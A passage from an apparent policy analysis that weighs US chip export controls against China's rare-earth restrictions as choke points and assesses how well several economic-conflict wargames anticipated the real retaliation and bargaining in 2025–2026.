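Analysts disagree about which country can keep up this kind of pressure longer. Like the Carnegie analysts, Camba thinks restricting minerals drives buyers to other suppliers, as happened after China stopped selling to Japan in 2010, so rare-earth controls do most of their damage at the start. Stockpiles reduce the early damage. The US government holds enough to keep some defence production going for several months, and Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply.

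He thinks American chip controls last longer because each new generation of chips renews the gap. The United States and its allies make about 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. He also cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought around 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, only 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. In his view, selling China older chips strengthens American leverage because it keeps Chinese firms dependent on American hardware and helps pay for the next generation.

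CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues the opposite, calling the controls "at best a short-term palliative". Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cut off in 2019, reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million chiplets for its AI processors. CXMT and other Chinese memory-chip makers went from almost none of the world market to 5 percent in five years. American companies lose sales that would have paid for research.

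The CSIS analysts and Camba agree more than they seem to. The analysts accept that controls on equipment may work, because the machines are heavy, few and hard to install without help. Camba's case rests largely on the same machines. They disagree about how soon China can build its own, which is probably years away for the most advanced lithography.

Events in 2026 partly support each side. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers made their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, Chinese laboratories still prefer American chips after four years of controls, which supports Camba, but they can also get them despite the controls. Beijing kept out most of the H200s, which weakens Camba's argument for selling older chips.

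His account of rare earths also looks too optimistic about the near term. The April 2025 licensing still holds down shipments twenty months later. He concedes that dysprosium and terbium are slow to replace, and expects many of the new mines and refineries to reach full capacity only in the early 2030s. He argues that a rare-earth ban hurts China's own manufacturers by raising domestic prices, citing a 40 percent jump in August 2025. But he attributes that jump to a shipment disruption, and an export ban would normally leave more material in China.

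Frequent use may weaken both choke points. When Washington restricted chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved money into Chinese alternatives and, according to CSIS, its sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. Allies are also less willing to adopt a security measure when they see Washington trade it away. Kilcrease (2025) points out in *Choking on Export Controls?* that Japan and the Netherlands had never fully matched the US controls.

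This dispute matters little for a race to AGI that lasts a year or two, because neither choke point would lose its force that quickly. Camba counts the early damage from rare-earth restrictions as a weakness, but in such a short race it would be an advantage for China. China got the H20 concession within about two months of introducing its licensing, mostly because of the halt in May.

### What the players foresaw

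The economic-conflict games predicted the kind of retaliation fairly well. The China team in MIT's 2023 game withheld industrial inputs and hit countries that had imposed no sanctions, as the real rare-earth rule did in April 2025. The China players in CSIS's game held back from restricting rare earths, but even that was a reasonable guess about Beijing in 2019, and it held for more than five years.

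CNAS's March 2025 trade game was the most accurate about how rounds end. It ended in a temporary deal after the simulated President Trump held back his own team's harsher measures. A year later, the real administration followed the same pattern when it decided not to add DeepSeek to the Entity List.

The games missed how quickly China would learn to retaliate. MIT's game, for example, used one-year turns, so it could not distinguish a reply after one day from a reply after nine months. A team that knows it will lose access to magnets within a week may be more reluctant to announce a chip ban than one that expects retaliation next year. When China actually halted magnet exports, Washington had to bargain within weeks, before its own measures could have much effect.

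Players also paid little attention to what happens when a ban ends. No US team in the games is known to have restored China's access to chips in exchange for minerals, as Washington did in June 2025, and no China team turned down chips it was offered. The closest case was in GPS-Bench, where the simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they encouraged self-reliance. The real Beijing, though, may have held back the H200s partly in the hope of getting newer chips. A player who plans to lift a chip ban as a reward should consider that China may no longer want the chips.

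The timing of real controls can also have little to do with the rival country. The November 2026 rule followed a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive, which drew attention to chips that Chinese companies were using abroad. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying his return posed no risk to national security. Beijing had to decide whether the rule was a considered change of policy towards China or a response to bad publicity in Washington.

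The games mostly treat China's compute as chips inside China. In reality, a large share seems to be in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries whose governments nobody plays, and a US team that wanted to cut it off would also have to persuade or threaten those governments.
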